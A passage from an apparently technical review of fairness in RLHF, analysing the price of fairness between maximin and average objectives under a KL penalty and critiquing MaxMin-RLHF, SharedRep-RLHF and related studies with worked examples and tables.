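The last two columns can differ a great deal, even in sign. The formula gives the loss in the developer's training objective, which includes the KL penalty. The average policy usually gets a higher raw reward partly by moving further from the reference model, which increases its KL penalty. At β = 0.25 the raw average falls by 0.016, but a smaller penalty offsets 0.0136 of this, leaving the loss of 0.0025.

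At β = 1 the raw price is negative. The average policy barely moves from the reference model, while the maximin policy moves further to help the first group, which also raises the raw average. The average policy still scores higher on its own objective, because the penalty for the maximin policy's extra movement exceeds the reward it adds. An experiment that reports only raw rewards can therefore show a zero or negative price of fairness simply because the maximin policy moved further.

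Comparing policies at the same KL divergence avoids this problem. If the maximin policy and the average-maximizing policy are each optimal within the same KL limit, the maximin policy cannot have the higher average. One of Son and colleagues' comparisons comes close to holding the divergence equal. They had a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, write its answers in blocks of 16 tokens, choosing each block from 16 candidates with either adverse or equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The upper bounds on the KL divergence were nearly the same, 27.7 and 28.1. GPT-4o scored the answers on both objectives, and the lower of the two scores beat the reference answer's lower score 59.1 percent of the time with adverse weights and 57.6 percent with equal weights. By comparison, a model they fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on the equal-weight reward had a divergence of 336.

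### When the loss is small

The loss is small when the groups agree on how much better one response is than another. If one group rates every response to a prompt exactly 2 points higher than the other group does, r₁ − r₂ is constant, so its variance is zero. A constant difference can still change the adverse weights, because the maximin objective compares reward levels, but this doesn't affect the policy.

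Groups may also rank the responses in the same order but differ in how much they care. Every weighting then favours the same response, and the weights affect only how strongly training pushes towards it. If the penalty is weak, all the resulting policies give that response nearly every time, and the loss almost disappears.

The price of fairness can be zero even when the groups have different favourites, provided that some response suits everyone. Suppose A is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, B is worth 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 to both. Without a penalty, the average and maximin objectives both lead to always giving C, so the price is zero. The groups' sharp disagreement about A and B doesn't affect the price because neither policy gives those responses.

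Finally, the loss is small when the adverse weights are close to the developer's own. This happens when the average policy already satisfies the groups about equally, either by coincidence or because their losses on different prompts cancel out. In the worked case, the adverse weights become equal at a β of about 0.36, and the two policies are then identical even though the groups disagree as much as before.

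### When the loss is large

Opposed rankings have the opposite effect. If the second group's reward r₂ equals −r₁, the difference r₁ − r₂ is 2r₁, and its variance is four times that of r₁. If the average policy also consistently favours one group, both factors in the formula are large.

Adding groups raises the worst-case bounds and also tends to increase the loss itself. Each group's share of an equal-weight average shrinks, so protecting one group requires a larger shift in weights. Son and colleagues tested up to ten values, such as autonomy, justice and compassion, as separate objectives. The lowest reward tended to fall as they added values, with both adverse and equal weights. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since adding a group can never raise the minimum for a given policy.

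The price of fairness is particularly high when helping one group a little means large losses for the others. Suppose A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.1 to the second, while B is worth 0.2 to both. With equal weights and no penalty, the average objective leads to always giving A and the maximin objective to always giving B. Switching from A to B lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.2, a price of 63.6 percent, while the second group gains only 0.1. The bound of 11.1 percent doesn't apply because the groups' maximum rewards differ. The first group loses eight times what the second gains, so a weighted average would favour B only if the second group had more than eight ninths of the weight. Adverse weights this lopsided indicate that the worst-off group gains little compared with what the others lose.

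### The effect of a strong KL penalty

A strong penalty keeps all the policies close to the reference model and therefore close to each other. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that, for a given reward, the best policy's divergence from the reference model never rises as the penalty gets stronger.

When β is large, changing the weights changes a group's satisfaction by approximately the covariance between its reward and d, divided by β. The worst-group gain and the loss therefore both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/β. In the worked case with β = 10, the lowest satisfaction rises by 0.019 and the loss is 0.007.

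Liu proves that under a strong penalty even the untrained reference policy is nearly optimal. By the same kind of argument, for a single response with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy scores at most 1/(8β) below the best score. With β = 10 this is 0.0125, whatever the weights. A low price under a strong penalty is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree, because the penalty may have left the developer little room to help anyone.

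For moderate values of β, the pattern is less regular. In the worked case, the worst-group gain is 0.033 at β = 0.25 but 0.105 at β = 1, because the worst-off group changes. The reference model gives the first group 0.5 and the second 0.75. The first group remains worse off under a strong penalty, but a weak penalty lets the average policy move so far towards A that the second group becomes worse off.

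Son and colleagues varied the penalty's strength over a hundredfold range and found that a strong penalty made their method behave like equal weighting, while a weak one concentrated the weights on harmlessness, the lower-scoring objective. In the exact problem, by contrast, a very strong penalty puts all the weight on whichever group the reference model serves worst, as in the table's last row. The discrepancy probably comes from their algorithm, which starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps whose size is proportional to 1/β, so the weights hardly move under a strong penalty.

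### Measuring conflict before training

Using the formula requires reward models and an estimate of the adverse weights. A developer might prefer a warning sign that is easier to obtain. The simplest is how often the groups, or objectives, prefer different responses in the same pair.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in this way in 53.8 percent of response pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates several aspects of response quality, at least two objectives conflicted in 11.9 percent of pairs when three objectives were considered, 15.9 percent with four and 17.9 percent with five. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because each added objective is another chance for a conflict.

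To test whether conflict matters, Li and colleagues trained models on equally large subsets with 0, 30, 60 and 90 percent conflicting pairs. They used two DPO-based methods and two pairs of objectives. Models trained on more conflicting pairs achieved worse trade-offs between the objectives. With one method, models trained on 90 percent conflicting pairs performed close to the level of the model before preference training. Li and colleagues then had models write new responses that scored higher than both originals on every objective, and training on these improved the results. This fits the example of response C above, where a good compromise removes the price of fairness.

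Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* whether such measurements can predict the outcome of training. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from HelpSteer, rated by people, and three from UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. Before training, they measured the conflict rate and the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses from the reference model, one per prompt. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models at several weightings and tested them on 400 new prompts.

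| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weightings at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 0.10 | two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | −0.16 | one |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | 0.16 | none |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0.88 | none |
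| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0.85 | none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0.81 | none |

The measurements predicted the HelpSteer results well and the UltraFeedback results badly. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of the failure to long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When they generated new answers from the same models with repetition suppressed, the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so the apparent conflict came at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez could not tell whether the new answers were really better or the scoring model was biased against repetition. They also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results.

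Even a successful prediction here is only indirect evidence about the price of fairness, because both objectives can improve on the reference model while a trade-off remains between them. The loss depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, but the correlation compares responses to different prompts, so it may be high merely because some prompts are easier than others. The conflict rate avoids that problem but ignores how much each group gains or loses. In the example with A, B and C, the groups disagree about every pair, so the conflict rate is 100 percent, but the price is zero.

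Both studies concern objectives, and groups of people may disagree less often than objectives conflict. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers who judged the same pairs in the MultiPref dataset. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. On 246 similar items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. These rates probably underestimate disagreement between groups, since unanimous pairs tend to be easy. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts who judged a pair disagreed about half the time. Grouping people by a label such as "expert" may therefore miss most of the disagreement that a maximin policy would need to address.

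Despite the reversals, both sides ranked the six models in each dataset in the same order, so a developer who compared only overall scores would have seen no conflict.

### Candidate responses that hide disagreement

Any measure of conflict between groups depends on which responses people compare. Two groups may want very different answers, but if the responses are all alike, their choices will show little of that difference.

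Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem occurs in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. For the prompts in the main analysis, one response was balanced, two represented opposite poles of a value dimension, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The two value dimensions, from research on the World Values Survey, contrast secular with traditional values and self-expression with survival (economic and physical security).

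People's preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of the human preference scores fell within the range of the models' scores. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of four sampled answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help.

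Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by asking a model to write four at once that represented diverse values, a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent.

The researchers then tested the effect on training, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with demographically diverse people. A GPT-4o judge picked the candidate response that better expressed a chosen value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary candidates, even those from 21 different models, beat the original models only about as often as chance. Models trained on the more varied candidates won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results,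 the experiment measures how well models can learn a preference from each set of candidates, not how much people would like the answers.

Similar candidate responses can make the estimated price of fairness too low. A reward model trained without comparisons between traditional and secular answers has little basis for scoring the difference, so groups that disagree about such answers will appear to have nearly the same reward.

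Second, the price may really be low because the reference model rarely gives the answers that one group wants. Suppose it gives such an answer once in a thousand times, and the answer is worth 1 more than the alternatives. With a penalty weight of β = 1, training on that group's reward alone raises the frequency only to 2.7 in a thousand. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96 percent. At β = 1, the developer therefore sees a low price and a small worst-group gain, because the policies that the penalty permits can do little for that group.

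The survey results are consistent with a low price of fairness. In each country, preferences had a single peak close to the balanced response. If many people on both sides like balanced answers nearly as much as their favourites, such answers could serve as response C. But the survey alone can't establish how large the price is, because a person's choice of favourite doesn't show how much less they like their second choice.

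Measuring conflict between groups also requires several people to judge the same responses. Jha notes that PRISM cannot support this because each conversation has only one participant. Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can compare groups directly on those prompts.

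## MaxMin-RLHF: training on the lowest-scoring group

A developer can train towards the maximin policy without first working out the adverse weights. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, repeatedly checks during training which group has the lowest score and trains on that group's reward until another group has the lowest score. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe it as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. In the published results, the minority gains a good deal, the majority loses almost nothing, and average satisfaction goes up, so at face value the price of fairness is negative.

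### Sorting the annotators

The method needs to know which annotator made each comparison, but not which group the annotator belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Two steps then alternate:

1. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable.
2. The developer refits each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now in its group.

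The steps repeat until the groups stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a statistical model when some information is missing, in this case each annotator's group. Many versions of EM give each annotator a probability of belonging to each group, but Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to a single group.

The sorting is much more reliable when each annotator has made several comparisons. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and the other gives each 0.4. After one comparison, the first model fits 1.75 times as well, which could easily be chance. The probabilities multiply, so after ten comparisons it fits about 270 times as well.

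The number of groups also matters. If the developer chooses two, an annotator who wants a third kind of answer still ends up in one of them, and the maximin objective can't protect that annotator separately.

### Updating the policy

Policy training then proceeds in rounds. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and every group's reward model scores the answers. The group with the lowest average score becomes the target for that round. The developer updates the policy to increase the target group's reward minus the usual KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how much the policy can change in one step. The updated policy generates new answers in the next round, so the target group can change.

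In the two-response example, the first group values response A at 1 and B at 0, while the second values A at 0.5 and B at 1. Suppose the policy starts by giving A half the time, there is no KL penalty, and each update is proportional to how fast the target group's satisfaction changes with A's share. An update for the first group might raise A's share by 2 percentage points, and an update for the second would lower it by 1 point. The first group starts with lower satisfaction, 0.5 against 0.75, so the first nine updates all go to that group and bring A's share to 68 percent. The second group's satisfaction is then lower, and A's share stays close to the maximin value of two thirds, with two updates for the second group after each one for the first.

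The first group therefore receives a third of the later updates, equal to its adverse weight in this example. The alternation produces the adverse weights without a separate calculation.

Finding the lowest-scoring group requires comparing scores from reward models that the developer fitted separately. Each model has an arbitrary constant: adding the same number to all of its rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts, but it can change which group scores lowest. If we add 1 to both of the second group's rewards, the first group always has the lower score and the algorithm ends up always giving A. If we add 1 to both of the first group's rewards instead, it ends up always giving B.

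Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider combining the groups' rewards for a response into one score. They prove that if this score must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data, then under mild conditions it has to be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. The minimum is not such a sum, so a developer can use the maximin objective only after choosing a zero point for each group's rewards, for example by scoring the reference model's average answer as zero for every group.

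### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about single-reward RLHF. They define a group's alignment gap as how far the policy trained on pooled comparisons falls short of the best policy for that group, measured by the objective a developer would use if that group were the only one. The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap for a group with distinctive preferences, and the bound is higher when the group supplies less of the feedback.

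Suppose a reward model is trained on pooled feedback from two groups of annotators. The larger group provides 80 percent of the feedback and picks A over B 80 percent of the time, while the smaller group picks A only 20 percent of the time. A then wins 68 percent of the pooled comparisons, which is 12 points from the majority's rate and 48 points from the minority's. In general, with two groups, the pooled rate differs from a group's rate by (1 − η) times the difference between the groups, where η is that group's share of the feedback. A reward model that fits the pooled data is therefore wrong for both groups but further off for the smaller one, and so is the policy trained on it.

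With more than two groups, the theorem needs a group u that stands out. There must be some other group j whose choices differ more from u's than from those of any remaining group. If ε is the size of that margin, the bound on the alignment gap is proportional to

ε(1 − η) / β²

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues call u the minority, although what qualifies it is being an outlier and it need not be small.

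The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features of the response.
- The developer has unlimited data, so sampling error plays no role.
- The pooled reward model reproduces the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities exactly.
- The policies give every response at least some minimum probability.

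The third assumption generally fails, since Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones. The formula also contains an error. Its derivation squares a lower bound on the distance between two reward models, so ε and 1 − η should both be squared, which makes the guaranteed gap smaller.

The basic claim holds without most of this. By the loss formula in the previous section, the alignment gap equals β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own best policy, whatever form the rewards take, so it is positive whenever the two policies differ.

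But the same formula holds for every policy, including the maximin policy. If two groups have different best policies, no single model can be as good for each group as a model trained for that group alone, so the maximin policy has an alignment gap for at least one of them. The theorem proves this limit, but it doesn't show that maximin training comes closer to matching both groups' best policies. It also has no bearing on the price of fairness, because it compares each group's satisfaction with that group's own optimum and doesn't compare averages.

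### Film reviews

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated annotators, of whom 80 percent preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and the length of the text determined their labels. The single-reward model, trained on the pooled data, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The MaxMin model wrote reviews that were positive and short.

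These two groups hardly conflict. In the preference data, the majority cares little about length and the minority is indifferent to sentiment, so a short, positive review suits everyone, like the compromise response C in the previous section. The price of fairness should therefore be close to zero by construction. A policy trained to maximize the average of the two groups' rewards should also learn to write short, positive reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a pooled reward model can neglect a minority, but it can't show whether the maximin objective fixed this or whether having a separate reward model for each group was enough.

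The size of the minority matters too: when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller minorities, MaxMin-RLHF served them less well.

### Simulated annotators with opposite tastes

The larger experiment used groups that do conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on preference data from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*. GPT-4 played the annotators, guided by a one-sentence description of what to prefer. There were three pairs of groups:

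- P1 sets answers that an elementary school student could understand against answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- P2 sets concise answers against very informative ones.
- P3 sets friendly and funny answers against unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. EM sorted all of them correctly after its fourth iteration. This is an easy case because all the users in a group follow the same sentence and there are exactly as many groups as reward models.

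Before training any policy, Chakraborty and colleagues checked how often a single reward model picks the response a test user preferred. They repeated this for P1 with different ratios of majority to minority users in the training data. The last column below is a recalculation that weights the two groups by their shares of the training users.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Equal-weight average | Population-weighted average |
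|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1, the reward model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip would. At 10:1, it is wrong about them 58 percent of the time. Training a policy on such a reward pushes it away from the minority's preferences more often than towards them.

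The equal-weight average, which Chakraborty and colleagues report as the total accuracy, falls from 0.686 to 0.568. For the same models, the population-weighted average dips at 2:1 and then recovers to 0.689, slightly above where it started. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on a representative sample of its users would therefore see no deterioration.

At 1:1, one reward model predicts about two thirds of both groups' choices, which is surprisingly good for groups with opposite tastes. Part of the reason may be that the style of a pair revealed which group was choosing, because Jang and colleagues had a larger Tulu model write the candidate responses with the group's preference in its prompt.

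### The win rates

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had them answer the 50 open-ended prompts that Jang and colleagues had used. GPT-4 judged each answer against one from the original Tulu2-7B according to each group's preference. The table gives the win rates in percent, first for the majority and then for the minority.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
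| Single reward, 1 : 1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2 : 1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 55.56 / 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6 : 1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10 : 1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

MaxMin-RLHF has a higher minority win rate than the single-reward model in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain is 16 points, on P1 at 2:1. The majority win rate is lower in only three comparisons, by at most 1.05 points. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of over 33 percent for minority groups. This matches the relative increase on P1 from 45.08 to 60.00, a gain of about 15 percentage points.

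The average also rises when each group is weighted by its share of the population, so the gain doesn't depend on giving the minority half the weight. On P3 at 6:1, the majority has six sevenths of the weight, and its win rate is slightly lower with MaxMin-RLHF, 57.78 against 58.06. The population-weighted average still rises from 56.4 to 57.5, because the minority gains 8.9 points. These two averages give a price of fairness of −1.8 percent. The population-weighted average is higher with MaxMin-RLHF in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.7 and 5.2 points.

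A model can please both users who want friendly answers and users who want unfriendly ones. If the judges for the two groups saw the same pairs of answers and had strictly opposite preferences, their win rates would add up to 100. For MaxMin-RLHF, they add up to 113 on P3 and 118 on P1. Training apparently also improved something that GPT-4 rewarded under either description, perhaps general quality. This common ground makes a low price of fairness more plausible.

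### Noise and unequal training data

With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The real uncertainty may be larger, because leaving out ties reduces the number of comparisons. Jang and colleagues leave ties out of their win rates, and Chakraborty and colleagues appear to do the same. If all 50 comparisons had been decided, each win rate would be a multiple of 2 percent, but a win rate of 57.78 percent, for example, matches 26 wins in 45.

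The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if the same prompts are hard for both models. The majority's measured losses of about a point or less are therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of 10 points. Even the largest minority gain, 16 points, is only about one and a half standard errors.

Averaged over the three preference pairs, the minority gains 11.8 points over the 10:1 models, with a standard error of just under 6, so an improvement over very unbalanced training is fairly likely. The average gain over the 1:1 models is 4.3 points, which could well be chance.

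The single-reward models trained on 1:1 data are also the only like-for-like comparison with MaxMin-RLHF. The tables give one MaxMin result for each preference pair, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe its training data as evenly split between the two groups. The single-reward models at 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1 therefore apparently differ from it in both the training method and the share of minority users in the data. On P3, the minority's win rate rises from 46.67 with the 6:1 single-reward model to 52.62 with the 1:1 model and 55.56 with MaxMin-RLHF, so balancing the data accounts for two thirds of the gain. On P1, it accounts for half of the minority's 16-point gain over the 2:1 model.

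A developer with unbalanced data could aim for the first part of these gains without a maximin objective by giving the minority's comparisons more weight, provided someone knows which comparisons those are.

People might also disagree with the judge. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and graded the results, so the experiment measures how well training transmits GPT-4's reading of a sentence. Jang and colleagues checked their own GPT-4 judgements against those of crowdworkers, and the two sometimes differed by as much as the effects in this experiment. When they compared a model trained with ordinary RLHF to one that only had the preferences in its prompt, the RLHF model won 38 percent of the time according to GPT-4 and 53 percent according to the crowdworkers.

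### Why the price is not really negative

The price of fairness compares the maximin policy's average with the highest average among all permitted policies. It can't be negative, because the maximin policy is itself permitted. Chakraborty and colleagues' baseline is single-reward RLHF, which optimizes something other than the average. Even if a million prompts and human judges confirmed the rise from 56.4 to 57.5, it would show only that this baseline was not the best policy for the average.

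Using the single-reward model as the baseline can be misleading, as the two-response example shows. When the first group supplies 40 percent of the annotators and there is no KL penalty, single-reward RLHF always gives B, which has an average of 0.6, although A has an average of 0.7. The maximin policy's average is 0.667. The price of fairness therefore appears to be −11.1 percent when measured against the single-reward model, but the true price, measured against always giving A, is 4.8 percent.

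*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are more than two responses, the pooled reward model ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The model therefore favours responses that annotators often prefer, even if only slightly.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user:

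| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, so the pooled reward model scores medium summaries highest. The maximin objective also leads to medium summaries, since they are the only kind that the third type values. Without a KL penalty, the two methods produce the same policy, so an experiment that compared them would find a price of zero, although the true price is 25 percent. A single-reward baseline can therefore hide a substantial price as well as produce a negative one.

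Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far single-reward RLHF can fall short in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a sharpness parameter determines how consistently users pick the response they value more. The worst-case distortion of RLHF grows at least in proportion to the sharpness without a KL limit, and can grow exponentially with one.

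Some of this loss is unavoidable when each user contributes a single anonymous comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that every training method then has a worst-case distortion of at least about half the sharpness, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify the best policy. MaxMin-RLHF also uses data on which comparisons come from the same annotator. Its advantage over single-reward RLHF may come mostly from that extra information rather than from the maximin objective.

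Using separate reward models can by itself make predictions of each group's judgements much more accurate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) compares a pooled reward model with separate ones for a majority and two minorities. With separate models, agreement with the minorities' own judgements rose from 41.2 to 68.8 percent for one and from 40.3 to 73.1 percent for the other. Agreement with the majority's judgements also rose, from 56.2 to 63.5 percent. Pooling had made predictions worse for all three groups, so separating the models involved no trade-off between them.

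To measure the price of fairness, Chakraborty and colleagues would have needed one more policy, trained on the weighted average of the scores from the same two EM reward models instead of on the lower score. That policy should also have about the same KL divergence from the original model as the MaxMin policy. Later work, including *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), does compare the minimum and the average of the same group scores.

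Without that baseline, the P3 results give little information about the size of the price. Leaving noise aside, the best population-weighted average at 6:1 is at least 57.5, since MaxMin-RLHF reached it. If both groups could reach the same maximum win rate and training found the true maximin policy, the price could be anywhere from zero to 41.7 percent. The upper limit comes from the 2011 theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues, with the tighter bound that Cao and colleagues later proved for unequal weights.

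## Errors in estimating what each group wants

The range of zero to 41.7 percent for the P3 experiment assumes that training found the true maximin policy. In practice, developers train on estimated rewards, compare the resulting policy with a baseline that also rests on estimates, and score both on a limited number of prompts. Poor estimates of a small group's rewards usually raise the measured price of fairness above what is necessary, while a baseline that misses the best average lowers the measured price. Noise in the test scores has little systematic effect on the price, but it can halve the apparent worst-group gain or nearly double it.

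### Small groups supply little data

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so if a group supplies 1 percent of 10,000 comparisons, its model has only 100 to learn from. When the minority in the film-review test was small, Mukherjee and colleagues found a clear gap between its score under a policy trained on the learned rewards and its score under one trained on the true rewards. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20 percent.

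The maximin objective is more sensitive to scarce data than the average objective. If a group makes up a share s of both the population and the N comparisons, the typical error in its estimated rewards is proportional to 1/√(sN). A population-weighted average multiplies this error by s, giving √(s/N), which shrinks with the group. The maximin objective multiplies it by the group's adverse weight w, giving w/√(sN), which grows as the group shrinks. With s = 1 percent, N = 10,000 and w = 0.5, the error affects the maximin objective fifty times as much as the average.

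The developer also has to identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the extra data needed to do this grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap would require about 16 times as many comparisons. They measure the gap by how random each group's own best policy is. This measure relies on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward has the most random best policy. The lemma cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is lowest but doesn't change any group's best policy. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, but groups with similar scores are still harder to tell apart.

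### Sharing features between groups

Groups that disagree about some things usually agree about others. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses this common ground to improve the minority's reward model. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (768 for GPT-2). A shared layer condenses these into K features, which can be thought of as traits such as brevity or correctness. Each group's reward is its own weighted sum of these features. Policy training then follows the maximin objective as before.

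Every group's comparisons help fit the shared layer, and only the K weights are specific to each group. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the error in each group's rewards therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N rather than 1/√N_u, where N is the total number of comparisons and N_u is the number from group u. For a group that supplies 1 percent of the comparisons, that would cut the error to about a tenth.

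This guarantee is too strong as stated, because it would also cover a group that supplied no comparisons, and there would be no way to determine that group's weights. The proof wrongly treats the estimation error as the same for every group. Pooling should still help when there are many groups and few features, since a small group then needs to supply only enough data to estimate a few weights.

The experiments, however, had two groups and at least two features. With as many features as groups, the shared layer can use one feature for each group, so the best possible fit is the same as with separate reward models. Any improvement in these experiments must come from something the theory doesn't cover. One plausible source is the gradual way networks learn, since the majority's data can shape features that the minority's score also uses.

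Mukherjee and colleagues ran three tests with simulated groups:

- In a second version of the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave 70 percent of the weight to positive sentiment and 30 percent to brevity.
- In the mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school problems. Both groups gave 20 percent of the weight to correct answers. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to step-by-step, Socratic explanation for the minority.
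- In the dialogue test, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model answered users. The majority gave 30 percent of the weight to helpfulness and 70 percent to harmlessness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness.

The table shows each group's average true score under MaxMin-RLHF and then under SharedRep-RLHF. The "true rewards" columns give the scores of a maximin policy trained on the groups' actual scoring rules.

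| Test | Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin → SharedRep | Minority, true rewards | Majority score, MaxMin → SharedRep | Majority, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.808 | 0.445 → 0.693 | 0.848 |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.592 → 0.767 | 0.848 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.808 | 0.523 → 0.750 | 0.848 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 → 0.310 | 0.415 | 0.405 → 0.598 | 0.784 |
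| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 → 0.293 | 0.415 | 0.574 → 0.587 | 0.784 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 → 0.270 | 0.415 | 0.522 → 0.599 | 0.784 |
| Dialogue | 1% | −0.038 → 0.017 | 0.032 | −0.119 → −0.329 | 0.442 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF came closer than MaxMin-RLHF to the true-reward policy for both groups. With a 20 percent minority, the equal-weight average was 0.598 under MaxMin-RLHF, 0.738 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.828 under the true-reward policy. MaxMin-RLHF fell 28 percent short of the true-reward policy, and SharedRep-RLHF fell 11 percent short. All three policies pursue the same maximin objective, so none of this shortfall is a price of fairness. But an experimenter who compared MaxMin-RLHF with a well-trained average policy would count the shortfall as a price of fairness.

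The majority supplied at least 80 percent of the film-review data, but under MaxMin-RLHF it ended up further below its true-reward score than the minority did. Scarce minority data can harm the majority if training keeps targeting a poorly estimated minority reward. Separately fitted reward models also contain arbitrary constants, which may have contributed by making the wrong group look worst off. More data would not solve this problem, but the true scores avoid it because they share a common scale.

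Shared features did less well in the other two tests. On mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF helped minorities of up to 10 percent but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of 15 and 20 percent. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF was lower with a 5 percent share (0.137) than with a 1 percent share (0.239), so chance differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects. In the dialogue test, the majority was the worse-off group. With a 1 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, which is a worse result by the maximin standard.

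Average scores and win rates can also disagree. On film reviews with a 10 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the majority's average score from 0.592 to 0.767. But its win rate with the majority, measured against the true-reward policy, was 32.0 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for MaxMin-RLHF. This can happen if one model often wins narrowly and sometimes loses badly. Whether fairness appears to help or hurt the majority can therefore depend on the measure used.

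### What comparisons leave out

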